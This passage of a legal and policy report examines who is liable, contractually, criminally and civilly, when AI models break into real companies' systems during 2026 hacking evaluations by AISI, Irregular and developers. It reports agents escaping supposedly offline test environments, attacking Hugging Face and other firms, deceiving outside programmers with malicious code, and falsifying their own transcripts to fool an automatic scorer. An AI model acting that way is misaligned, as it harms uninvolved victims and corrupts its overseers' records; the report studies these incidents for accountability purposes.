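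The strongest objection to holding developers responsible for everything an outside evaluator does is that it would give them good reason to dictate the evaluator's methods and choose compliant testers. Outside evaluators are useful partly because developers do not control their work. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside access makes it harder for developers to report only favourable results, and a developer that supervised every step could weaken that check.

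Developers already have considerable power over evaluators. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, a few weeks after AISI disclosed the misconduct of Mythos 5. The timing doesn't show that the disclosure was the reason, and Anthropic says it is working to expand access to the model. But when an evaluator depends on a developer's goodwill for access, making the developer responsible for the evaluator's mistakes would give it another reason to refuse.

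Placing all the responsibility on the developer would also make evaluators less careful. AISI, a government institute, made its own decision to open the connection, and its specialists understood what that meant. It would be odd to treat the institute as a contractor that only followed Anthropic's instructions.

ICH E6 gives duties to others besides the sponsor. The investigator, usually a doctor who runs the trial at one site, has duties towards the participants. Firms working for the sponsor must manage the quality of their own work. An independent ethics committee also reviews the trial before it begins, and participants normally give informed consent. The people whom AI agents attacked had neither protection, so the case for strict duties is stronger in hacking tests than the comparison suggests.

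The sponsor rule therefore fits the Irregular cases better than it fits AISI's. Anthropic commissioned the Irregular tests for its own release decisions, selected the vendor and wrote the prompt. It should answer to the victims for the whole test, and Irregular should also answer for the environment it supplied. An independent evaluator such as AISI should answer for its own network, prompt and supervision. The developer remains responsible for training the model, telling the evaluator about known dangers, and checking the plan before it lifts a safeguard. It can check the plan without seeing the test questions or influencing the published results.

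AISI has since changed its approach to internet access during evaluations, the choice that mattered most, but accounts of the change differ. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* says the institute decided to run future evaluations without internet access, while AISI itself has announced tighter controls and case-by-case justification. AISI can adopt either policy on its own, which confirms that it could have prevented the July attacks, as could the developers.

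### What contracts should settle

Contracts for outside testing have traditionally protected the developer. Charnock and colleagues, writing before the incidents became public, recommended non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules of engagement to prevent an evaluator from leaking secrets or misusing a model. These measures are sensible, but contracts also have to protect third parties.

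Forrester, a research and advisory firm, recommends governing high-capability evaluations as offensive operations, with explicit authorisation, criteria for aborting a run and a named owner for any incident. For a test that two organisations share, the contract should answer at least these questions:

- Who may remove each safeguard, and for which runs?
- Who tests the connection, and who compares the result with the prompt?
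- Who watches the run, and can either party stop it without the other's consent?
- Who contacts an affected outsider, and who pays for the first repairs?

Irregular plans to document each challenge's setup and assumptions with its clients, which would help with the question about the connection. But these documents are only useful if someone checks them against the running system.

The contract can divide costs between the parties, but this should not delay compensation to a victim. Suppose a break-in costs a small company $100,000 and the contract assigns 60% to the evaluator and 40% to the developer. The company should be able to get the full amount from either one, and whichever firm pays can then recover the other's share. Otherwise the victim would have to wait while the two firms argued over their contract.

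The parties also need rules for faults discovered after the work ends. According to a commentary in SC Media, incident clauses usually cover a particular engagement. They require the vendor to notify the client if someone accesses the client's data or if the test involves an unauthorised action. The client may not be told if the vendor discovers a faulty environment while working for someone else.

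The commentary proposes that a vendor that finds a serious defect in a test environment should have to notify every client whose tests used the affected configuration. The vendor would report which runs were affected and when, which control failed, whether there was outside network activity, and what evidence is still missing. It would not have to report minor bugs, or faults in systems that the client never used.

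Irregular seems to have acted quickly once it knew about the problem. Anthropic notified it on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Contracts should require vendors to notify clients this quickly, since another vendor may be less willing to tell a client that its tests led to attacks on real companies.

The client also needs what the commentary calls a retrospective mapping right, under which it could ask the vendor to identify which of the client's past runs were exposed to the faulty configuration. The vendor could do this without revealing anything about other customers. A large developer may be able to search its own transcripts, as Anthropic did, but a smaller client may have no other way to find out.

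This right is of little use if the records no longer exist. The commentary warns that logs expire, and that the team running a test may not know which version of the environment another team supplied. The contract should therefore state how long the vendor keeps its records of each run, and that period has to be long enough to cover intrusions discovered months later. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so a vendor that deleted its records after six months might have been unable to say which other clients' tests had used the same connection.

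## Who could be held liable in law?

Only the owner of a computer system, or someone acting for the owner, can authorise access to it. Anthropic and Irregular could agree to let a model attack Irregular's simulated network, but they could not consent on behalf of the companies whose systems the model reached. Likewise, the developers' agreement to AISI's test covered only their own models, not anyone else's systems. Under section 17 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised if the person seeking it has no right to control access to the data and no consent from anyone who does.

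The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue OpenAI. This does not make the access authorised after the fact, and prosecutors can bring a case without the victim's support.

Most of the 2026 intrusions plainly lacked the owner's consent. AISI's case is harder because anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, so submitting the malicious code was not itself an intrusion. The code later ran in a container that Demir set up to examine it, and in GitHub's containers for untrusted code. AISI could argue that Demir and GitHub chose to run it, though Demir hardly agreed to let an agent search for his credentials.

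### What the criminal statutes require

Lack of consent does not make a crime on its own. A prosecutor also has to prove what the accused person intended or knew.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. As published in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including computers outside the United States. That covers nearly every machine on the internet. The table lists the American and British statutory offences closest to the 2026 intrusions.

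| Offence | Conduct | Required state of mind | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | Nowhere |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | Nowhere |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional access | For the damage only |
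| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access | The damage needs no particular state of mind |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to gain unauthorised access | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Nowhere |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | For the impairment of a computer or its data only |

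The maximum sentence under CFAA (a)(2) is normally one year for a first offence. It rises to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Section 1 of the British Act carries up to two years and section 3 up to ten.

Carelessness alone is not enough for any of these offences. A tester who negligently leaves a connection open but honestly believes the machine is offline has not committed any of them.

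### Can a company access a computer through a model?

A commentary on English law published by Mondaq, a website that carries articles from law firms, expresses doubt that the Computer Misuse Act would apply to an AI intrusion at all. The Act refers to a "person", and English law has not given AI systems legal personality. This means nobody can prosecute the model, but it does not settle whether a prosecutor could charge the people who ran it.

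Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act applies to a person who causes a computer to perform a function, and in section 3, doing an act includes causing it to be done. The CPS's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, adds that the computer can be the defendant's own. An operator who starts an agent on its own machine therefore seems to satisfy this part of section 1. For the section 1 offence, the attack doesn't have to succeed, but the operator must have intended to gain access that it knew was unauthorised.

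American law is similar. The CFAA's definition of a person includes companies, and people have always used software to break into computers. In 1991, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had crashed machines across the early internet. Morris had not meant to cause that damage, but the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. He was convicted even though his program spread without further instructions once he released it. However, Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, while the testers in 2026 meant their models to attack simulated ones.

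A court would probably not treat the model's intent as the company's. JawaPos' *Model AI OpenAI dan Anthropic Mulai Meretas Perusahaan Lain Tanpa Perintah Manusia* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, cites two American specialists. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer who handles hacking cases, thinks an AI agent cannot stand in for a human when a prosecutor has to prove intent. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubts that prosecutors could show that a model had legal intent.

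Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the US Justice Department, says that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Associated Press, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Transcripts of the model's reasoning would therefore not be enough, and a prosecutor would normally need evidence about the staff, such as a message in which an employee accepted that the agents would attack outsiders.

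### Is it enough to be reckless?

Lawyers disagree most about recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an American law-firm commentary, argues that the CFAA already contains a recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B). On this view, a company could be prosecuted for deliberately disabling a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to an outside network. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

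A company that carelessly runs a test in which a model breaks into real systems is not clearly liable under section (a)(5)(B) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Recklessness in that provision applies to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The provision would cover, for example, a hacker who breaks in on purpose and carelessly deletes a database.

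American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but only when someone believes a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoids confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the takeover of the package server and repaired the flaws they found before restarting the tests. They were not avoiding the facts, though they may have misjudged the remaining risk.

The argument for intent gets stronger as the behaviour becomes more predictable. English courts let a jury infer intent when the accused knew that a result was virtually certain. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs. If an operator repeated those 43 runs under the same conditions, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would be:

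1 − (34/43)^43 ≈ 0.99996.

Even if the true rate were 11%, the chance would be above 99%. These figures do not prove intent, because AISI's runs were not independent and many unsanctioned actions were not break-ins. But an operator who knew them and ran the test unchanged would find it harder to argue that it had merely taken a risk. No court appears to have considered this argument in a case about an AI test.

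### The three network conditions

The table applies the intent requirement to the ways in which models reached the internet.

| How the model got online | What the operator intended | Best argument for a prosecutor | Main weakness of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator granted access on purpose (AISI) | That agents use the internet for tools and attack only the range | AISI combined hacking instructions, disabled classifiers and an open connection | Using the internet is lawful, and nothing public suggests that AISI expected attacks on outsiders |
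| Someone left the connection open by mistake (Irregular's tests) | That the model stay offline | Either firm could have discovered the connection | Both firms believed the machines were offline |
| The models obtained access (OpenAI) | That the agents stay isolated | OpenAI restarted its tests after agents had taken over the package server | OpenAI had repaired the known flaws, and awareness of a risk is not intent |

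AISI's case looks the worst at first because it gave the access knowingly, but it told its agents to break into a network that it owned. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the access that an operator intends must be unauthorised. The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, so an operator who told an agent to break into strangers' machines could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose which ones.

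The Irregular cases are the weakest for a prosecutor because the firms were wrong about a basic fact. Their mistake may support a civil negligence claim, but it tends to show that they lacked the knowledge the criminal statutes require.

A prosecutor making a case against OpenAI would point to its decision to restart the tests on 7 July. But the company did not link its test to the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the main attack. If staff had known of the link on 11 July and left the agents running, the case would be much stronger, because they would have chosen to let the access continue.

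A developer that only supplies a model is less likely to be criminally liable than the operator. Section 3A of the British Act makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer offence. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI access to their models for a lawful test, and there is no public evidence that either company believed AISI would use them to commit a crime.

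### Charges and proposed changes to the law

Prosecutors have shown little interest in the companies. At a congressional hearing in September, FBI director Kash Patel said his agency should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney general Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate if anyone associated with AI broke criminal law. The specialists in TechCrunch's report thought prosecution would be more likely if a model disrupted critical infrastructure.

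*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over OpenAI's intrusions by 13 October, and that senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". If passed, the bill could supply the link between company and agent that the current statute lacks. Its effect would depend on whether an operator still had to intend the access.

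### Why the federal civil claim is difficult

A victim can also sue under the CFAA for compensation and an injunction, a court order that requires the defendant to do something or stop doing it. The case must involve one of five listed kinds of harm, the most relevant being a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Hugging Face's investigation very probably cost more than $5,000, but the few hours that Demir spent on the malicious code might not have.

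Damage to ten or more computers can increase a criminal sentence, but it is not among the harms that allow a private claim. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package would therefore have to prove financial loss or another listed harm, such as a threat to public safety. They have two years to sue, counted from the intrusion or from discovering the damage. The discovery date matters to companies that learned of an attack only when Anthropic told them.

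The larger obstacle is that a claimant must show a violation of the statute. *AI Gone Rogue* suggests that victims could seek damages on theories of recklessness or foreseeability, but a private claimant has to prove intentional access just as a prosecutor does, though to a lower standard of proof.

The CFAA also rules out private claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim could not use it to argue that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 badly. The exclusion applies only to CFAA claims, so it does not prevent a victim from making that argument under state law.

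In August, an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim that agents from Perplexity, an AI company, had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by accessing customers' accounts, the Indian Express reports. The ruling gives limited guidance on the 2026 tests because Perplexity's agents were acting for human users, while nobody had asked the models in the tests to visit the systems they attacked. Law firms quoted in the same report say that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion.

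### Negligence and the problem of economic loss

Negligence is a better fit for what went wrong because the claimant does not have to prove intent, only that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Ghappour thinks a civil claim is more viable for this reason. He regards the model as the company's tool, and says a company cannot deploy something that can break into systems and then disclaim responsibility for where it goes.

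A duty of care is probably easier to establish in California than in England. California's general rule, as summarised by its Senate Judiciary Committee, is that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property. In England, a claimant with a new kind of case has to persuade the court to recognise a duty by comparison with earlier cases. The commentary on English law leaves open whether an AI developer would owe a duty to a company in Hugging Face's position.

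A court would judge carelessness by what a reasonable tester would have done, including the checks described earlier. AISI's statement that its settings were common practice would help its defence but would not decide the case. Since a 1930s case about tugboats that went to sea without radios, American courts have held that a whole industry can be careless.

Whether an escape was foreseeable depends heavily on when it happened. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented, but also predicted that such incidents would become more common. The commentary on English law raises the question of whether the first escape was therefore unforeseeable and the next one will not be. OpenAI's own records make it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because its agents had already reached the internet in May. Anthropic has a better argument for its earliest intrusion, which happened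 months before any company had disclosed one. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

The defendants hold most of the evidence about these questions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused each incident held the main record of it, and reviewed that record only after some outside event. A lawsuit would let a victim demand transcripts and internal messages. But the victim generally could not use improvements the companies made afterwards to prove negligence, because American courts exclude such evidence to avoid discouraging repairs.

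The hardest problem for a claimant may be the kind of loss it suffered. Courts in both countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied this rule to local businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak, and rejected their negligence claims. A company that spent money on investigators and new passwords after an AI intrusion could face the same objection. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted might have a stronger claim, but courts have not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property.

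A company that loses only time and money because of a careless test could therefore fail in both a CFAA claim and a negligence claim. The federal statute expressly treats the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss but requires intent, while negligence law has no such requirement but may not cover that cost.

According to the Indian Express, employees of the breached company might also sue, as might customers whose data the intrusion exposed and shareholders if the company's value fell. It notes that customers might sue the breached company as well as the developer. A defendant could argue that the victim's own weak security contributed to the harm. In California, that defense would normally reduce the damages in a negligence claim rather than defeat the claim.

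### When a contractor ran the test

A firm that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence. Anthropic could try to rely on this rule by saying that Irregular supplied the faulty environment. OpenAI, Meta and Google could make the same argument in their own cases.

The rule does not protect a firm from liability for its own carelessness. Anthropic wrote the false statement about internet access, ran its models without classifiers, and did not check the connection. A victim could sue Anthropic for those failures even if it is not liable for Irregular's. American courts also make an exception for work that is especially dangerous without precautions, because a firm should not be able to pass on that danger by hiring someone else. Hacking tests could plausibly fall within this exception, but no court appears to have decided whether they do.

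A victim may be able to choose whom to sue. In California, when several defendants negligently cause the same harm, each can be liable for all of the victim's economic losses. The defendants can then claim against one another, as a shop that sold a faulty product might claim against the manufacturer.

### Is a hacking test an abnormally dangerous activity?

People who engage in some activities are liable for the resulting harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to someone who owned a tiger and left its cage unlocked. His comparison is an argument about negligence, because it blames the owner for being careless. The traditional rule is stricter and makes the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does even if the cage was securely locked.

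American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

The main obstacle for a victim is the question of whether reasonable care would have prevented the harm. A closed network would have prevented AISI's incident and all of those in Irregular's environments, which makes them look like ordinary negligence. The tests' value is also an obstacle, since developers use them to decide how to protect the public. A victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face has a better argument, because the models got through a barrier by exploiting a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. If capable models keep doing this despite good precautions,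 courts may be more inclined to treat the tests like explosives.

England has no equally broad doctrine. Its closest rule covers dangerous things that escape from one person's land and damage another's. Judges have kept that rule narrow, and it would be a poor fit for stolen data.

No court appears to have decided whether hacking tests are abnormally dangerous.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

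California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law, known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, before the first known intrusion.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that courts rely on foreseeability and blame to decide who is liable, but autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users foresee. To address this, the bill stops a company from using the system's autonomy as a complete defense.

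AB 316 does not make the company automatically liable, because defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. Anthropic could not argue that Mythos 5 acted alone, but it could argue that Irregular left the connection open. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. Permitted and forbidden defenses may be hard to separate in practice, since calling a model's conduct unforeseeable is close to saying that the model acted alone.

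The words "developed, modified, or used" clearly cover a developer and an operator who runs the model. It is less certain whether they cover a firm that only wrote the task or built the simulated network. Such a firm would gain little from the forbidden defence anyway, because the claim would concern its own environment.

### The first lawsuit

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) describes the suit as apparently the first against the company over the incident. LASST says "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

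Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", and cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming the agents.

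The Californian law is easier to apply to an AI agent than the CFAA is, because it covers causing access, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that the suit claims OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The complaint also quotes agents describing their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is much better evidence of what OpenAI knew than these quotations, which show what the agents wrote. AB 316 does not help LASST prove knowledge, because it only bars a defence.

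Another difficulty for LASST is that nobody hacked its systems. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of the affected computer sue, so LASST is instead using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident.

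California's Supreme Court gave that argument some support in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the cost of suing. OpenAI will probably dispute that LASST's briefings meet this test. It may also argue that AB 316 doesn't apply, since that law concerns harm an AI system causes to the claimant.

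LASST has asked the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. The order would largely repeat existing law, but OpenAI could be in contempt of court if it broke the order. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not doing so. Nvidia had by then agreed to buy Hugging Face.

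No judgment or settlement in the case appears to be public, and no court appears to have decided who is liable for an intrusion during an AI test. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### The European Union's exemption for testing

The EU's AI Act may not cover these tests. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts an AI system on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

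An open internet connection does not necessarily make a hacking test a real-world test under the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, to gather data and check that a system meets the Act's requirements. AISI's agents dealt with real people, but AISI had not recruited them and was not checking compliance with the Act. The argument that Irregular's and OpenAI's tests count as real-world testing is weaker still, because those tests were supposed to be offline. The same article notes that the boundary between the laboratory and the real world is often unclear.

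Losing the exemption would not automatically create many duties. The detailed procedure for real-world tests, published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to high-risk systems, which the law defines mainly by their purpose. A general model undergoing a hacking test may not be one.

The exemption also ends once a model is on the market or in service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply even when a model is used only inside the company that developed it. A developer could therefore find it harder to claim the exemption when testing a model its own staff already use than when testing one nobody has deployed.

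Even an exempt test must comply with other EU law, including the rules on personal data, so Article 2(8) does not permit a developer to enter anyone's computer. A court would also have to find that the Act applied to the test, and the known cases involve American companies, their contractor and a British institute.

### When the operator is a state body

AISI's public purpose does not give it a right to enter other people's systems. The Computer Misuse Act protects some police and investigative powers, but it defines an "enforcement officer" as a constable or someone else with a duty to investigate offences. This protection does not seem to cover AISI's researchers, because their job is to test models.

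The CFAA's exemption is no more helpful to AISI, which is British, because it covers lawful investigative, protective and intelligence work by American agencies. The statute's definition of a person includes governmental entities, so a public body is not outside the statute merely because it is part of a state.

English courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless Parliament said so or clearly implied it. This presumption could prevent a prosecution of AISI itself, though it would not normally excuse an official who personally committed an offence. A court may never have to consider the presumption, since AISI appears to have lacked the necessary intent.

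Civil claims in England are more straightforward. Since 1947, people have been able to sue the government for the negligence of its staff, much as they could sue a private employer. Courts are cautious about holding public bodies liable for failing to protect someone from a third party, but here the danger came from AISI's own test. A claimant would still have to prove a loss that the law of negligence covers, and AISI has reported no real-world harm.

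An American victim would have more trouble suing in American courts. Foreign states are generally immune from civil claims there, with exceptions for some commercial activities and some wrongs committed in the United States. In 2017, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by an American who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. AISI could make the same argument if its staff ran the test from Britain.

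A victim in the United States might find it easier to sue Anthropic or OpenAI than the institute that ran the test, because the developers do not have a state's immunity. The victim would still need evidence that the developers themselves were careless, for example by letting AISI switch off their classifiers without asking what would stop the agents from attacking outsiders.

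## Who has to be told about an intrusion, and who investigates it?

A victim can't respond to an intrusion, whether by changing its passwords or by suing, until it knows about it. In most of the 2026 cases, the people running the test had the best record of the attack, so victims and the public depended on them to find and report it.

### From intrusion to disclosure

The table covers each case from the intrusion to public disclosure. AISI's runs began on 25 July, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* dates the first unsanctioned actions to the next day.

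| Case | Intrusion | When the tester or developer found out | When victims found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| AISI | 26 to 28 July | 28 July | Some had noticed during the test; AISI notified those affected after stopping it | 4 August |
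| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Google says it made all three companies aware | 18 September |

Anthropic published only a week after starting its review on 23 July. But the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth, from January, took at least six months to find.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third. Its July report mentions notifying the PyPI team and the three organisations, one of which was the security company that ran Mythos 5's malicious package. The owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package may also have needed a warning, but the report does not mention them.

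Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own but still needed OpenAI to tell it who the attacker was. Demir, the student who found the malware in AISI's test, also needed to be told who was behind it, because he thought he was dealing with a human hacker.

Google did not announce the intrusions until the Wall Street Journal reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) says Google had known since the end of July, about seven weeks earlier. Google's explanation, as ETV Bharat reports it, was that its safety checks had worked as intended, but that is a poor reason for not disclosing three break-ins.

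In early August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients. It said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed intrusions. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* later reported that Irregular had confirmed informing the relevant developers in late July, so it already knew about the Google case when Martin asked.

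### Which laws require a report?

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Main deadline | Does it cover an intrusion during a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Only in narrow circumstances |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Much the same as California |
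| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, but less clearly for an unreleased model |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to a regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware | Yes, but the duty normally falls on the victim |
| California's data-breach law | The business that owns the data, to affected residents | 30 days after discovery or notice | Yes, but the duty normally falls on the victim |

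SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident". The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
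- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The 2026 intrusions are not known to have caused injury or damage on that scale, so the first three categories do not apply. A model can break into several companies and copy their data without the incident falling under any of those categories.

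The fourth category might cover the Hugging Face case, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. The exclusion for evaluations may not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their transcripts, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that this was cheating on a test, and that the falsification was too minor to show a greater catastrophic risk. AISI's case fits less well, because Mythos 5 deceived outside programmers, not its developer.

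The public may not find out how the companies read the law, because California exempts these reports from public-records requests.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident in 2025, which could have covered a model acting without a user's request if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act closely follows California's definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline will make little difference to intrusions that fall outside them.

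The EU code comes closer to covering the 2026 cases because it names cyberattacks and does not require anyone to be injured. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code adds detail to the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents. It is debatable whether a break-in at one small website is serious enough to require a report.

The Act exempts testing before release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. OpenAI's duty to report could therefore depend on the small minority of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and on whether that model was already on the European market.

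Data-breach laws apply whether the hacker is a person or a program, but they require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it. These laws protect personal information, so a company that lost only source code might not have to report anything.

None of the AI rules requires the developer to tell the victim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover firms that only test models, so neither would have required Irregular or AISI to report anything. If a contractor delays telling a developer about an intrusion, the developer's reporting period starts later, which is one reason to require prompt notice in the contract.

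Legislators could base the duty to report on loss of control instead of injury. A bill introduced after OpenAI's July disclosure, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let American officials order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". According to Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, this means a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, places three of the incidents at Level 2 on the institute's own scale for loss of control and lists disclosure standards among the open questions.

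A narrower rule would be easier to apply. It could require developers and evaluators to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's system during a test, and any serious attempt to gain it. Including attempts matters because AISI's agents mostly tried to trick people into accepting malicious code, and largely failed. The first public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI would all have met a 15-day limit. Google's would not have, although Google says it notified authorities at some point.

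### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

After people are notified of an intrusion, someone still has to establish how and why it happened. The review by Wijk and colleagues is the most detailed outside investigation of any of these cases, but OpenAI controlled much of its scope.

OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions by 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, but its answer could shift attention from the models to the benchmark.

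The agreement left out several other questions from METR's proposal, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation. With these exclusions, the review could describe what the agents did but could not judge the staff who let the tests continue.

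The investigators depended on OpenAI's data. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and around 1,300 transcripts, and interviewed nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems or question the internal model. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of intrusion, which could have skewed the sample.

OpenAI later supplied a larger set, which the investigators checked by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to its author's transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It is therefore unlikely that a large group of agents was missing, but the check did not cover events before the agreed dates or away from the board.

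Another weakness was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. It often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but say they might have missed lies.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report and could also comment on its structure and tone. One marked redaction removed details of how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. The company may have had good commercial reasons for this, but readers need those details to work out whether the training caused the behaviour.

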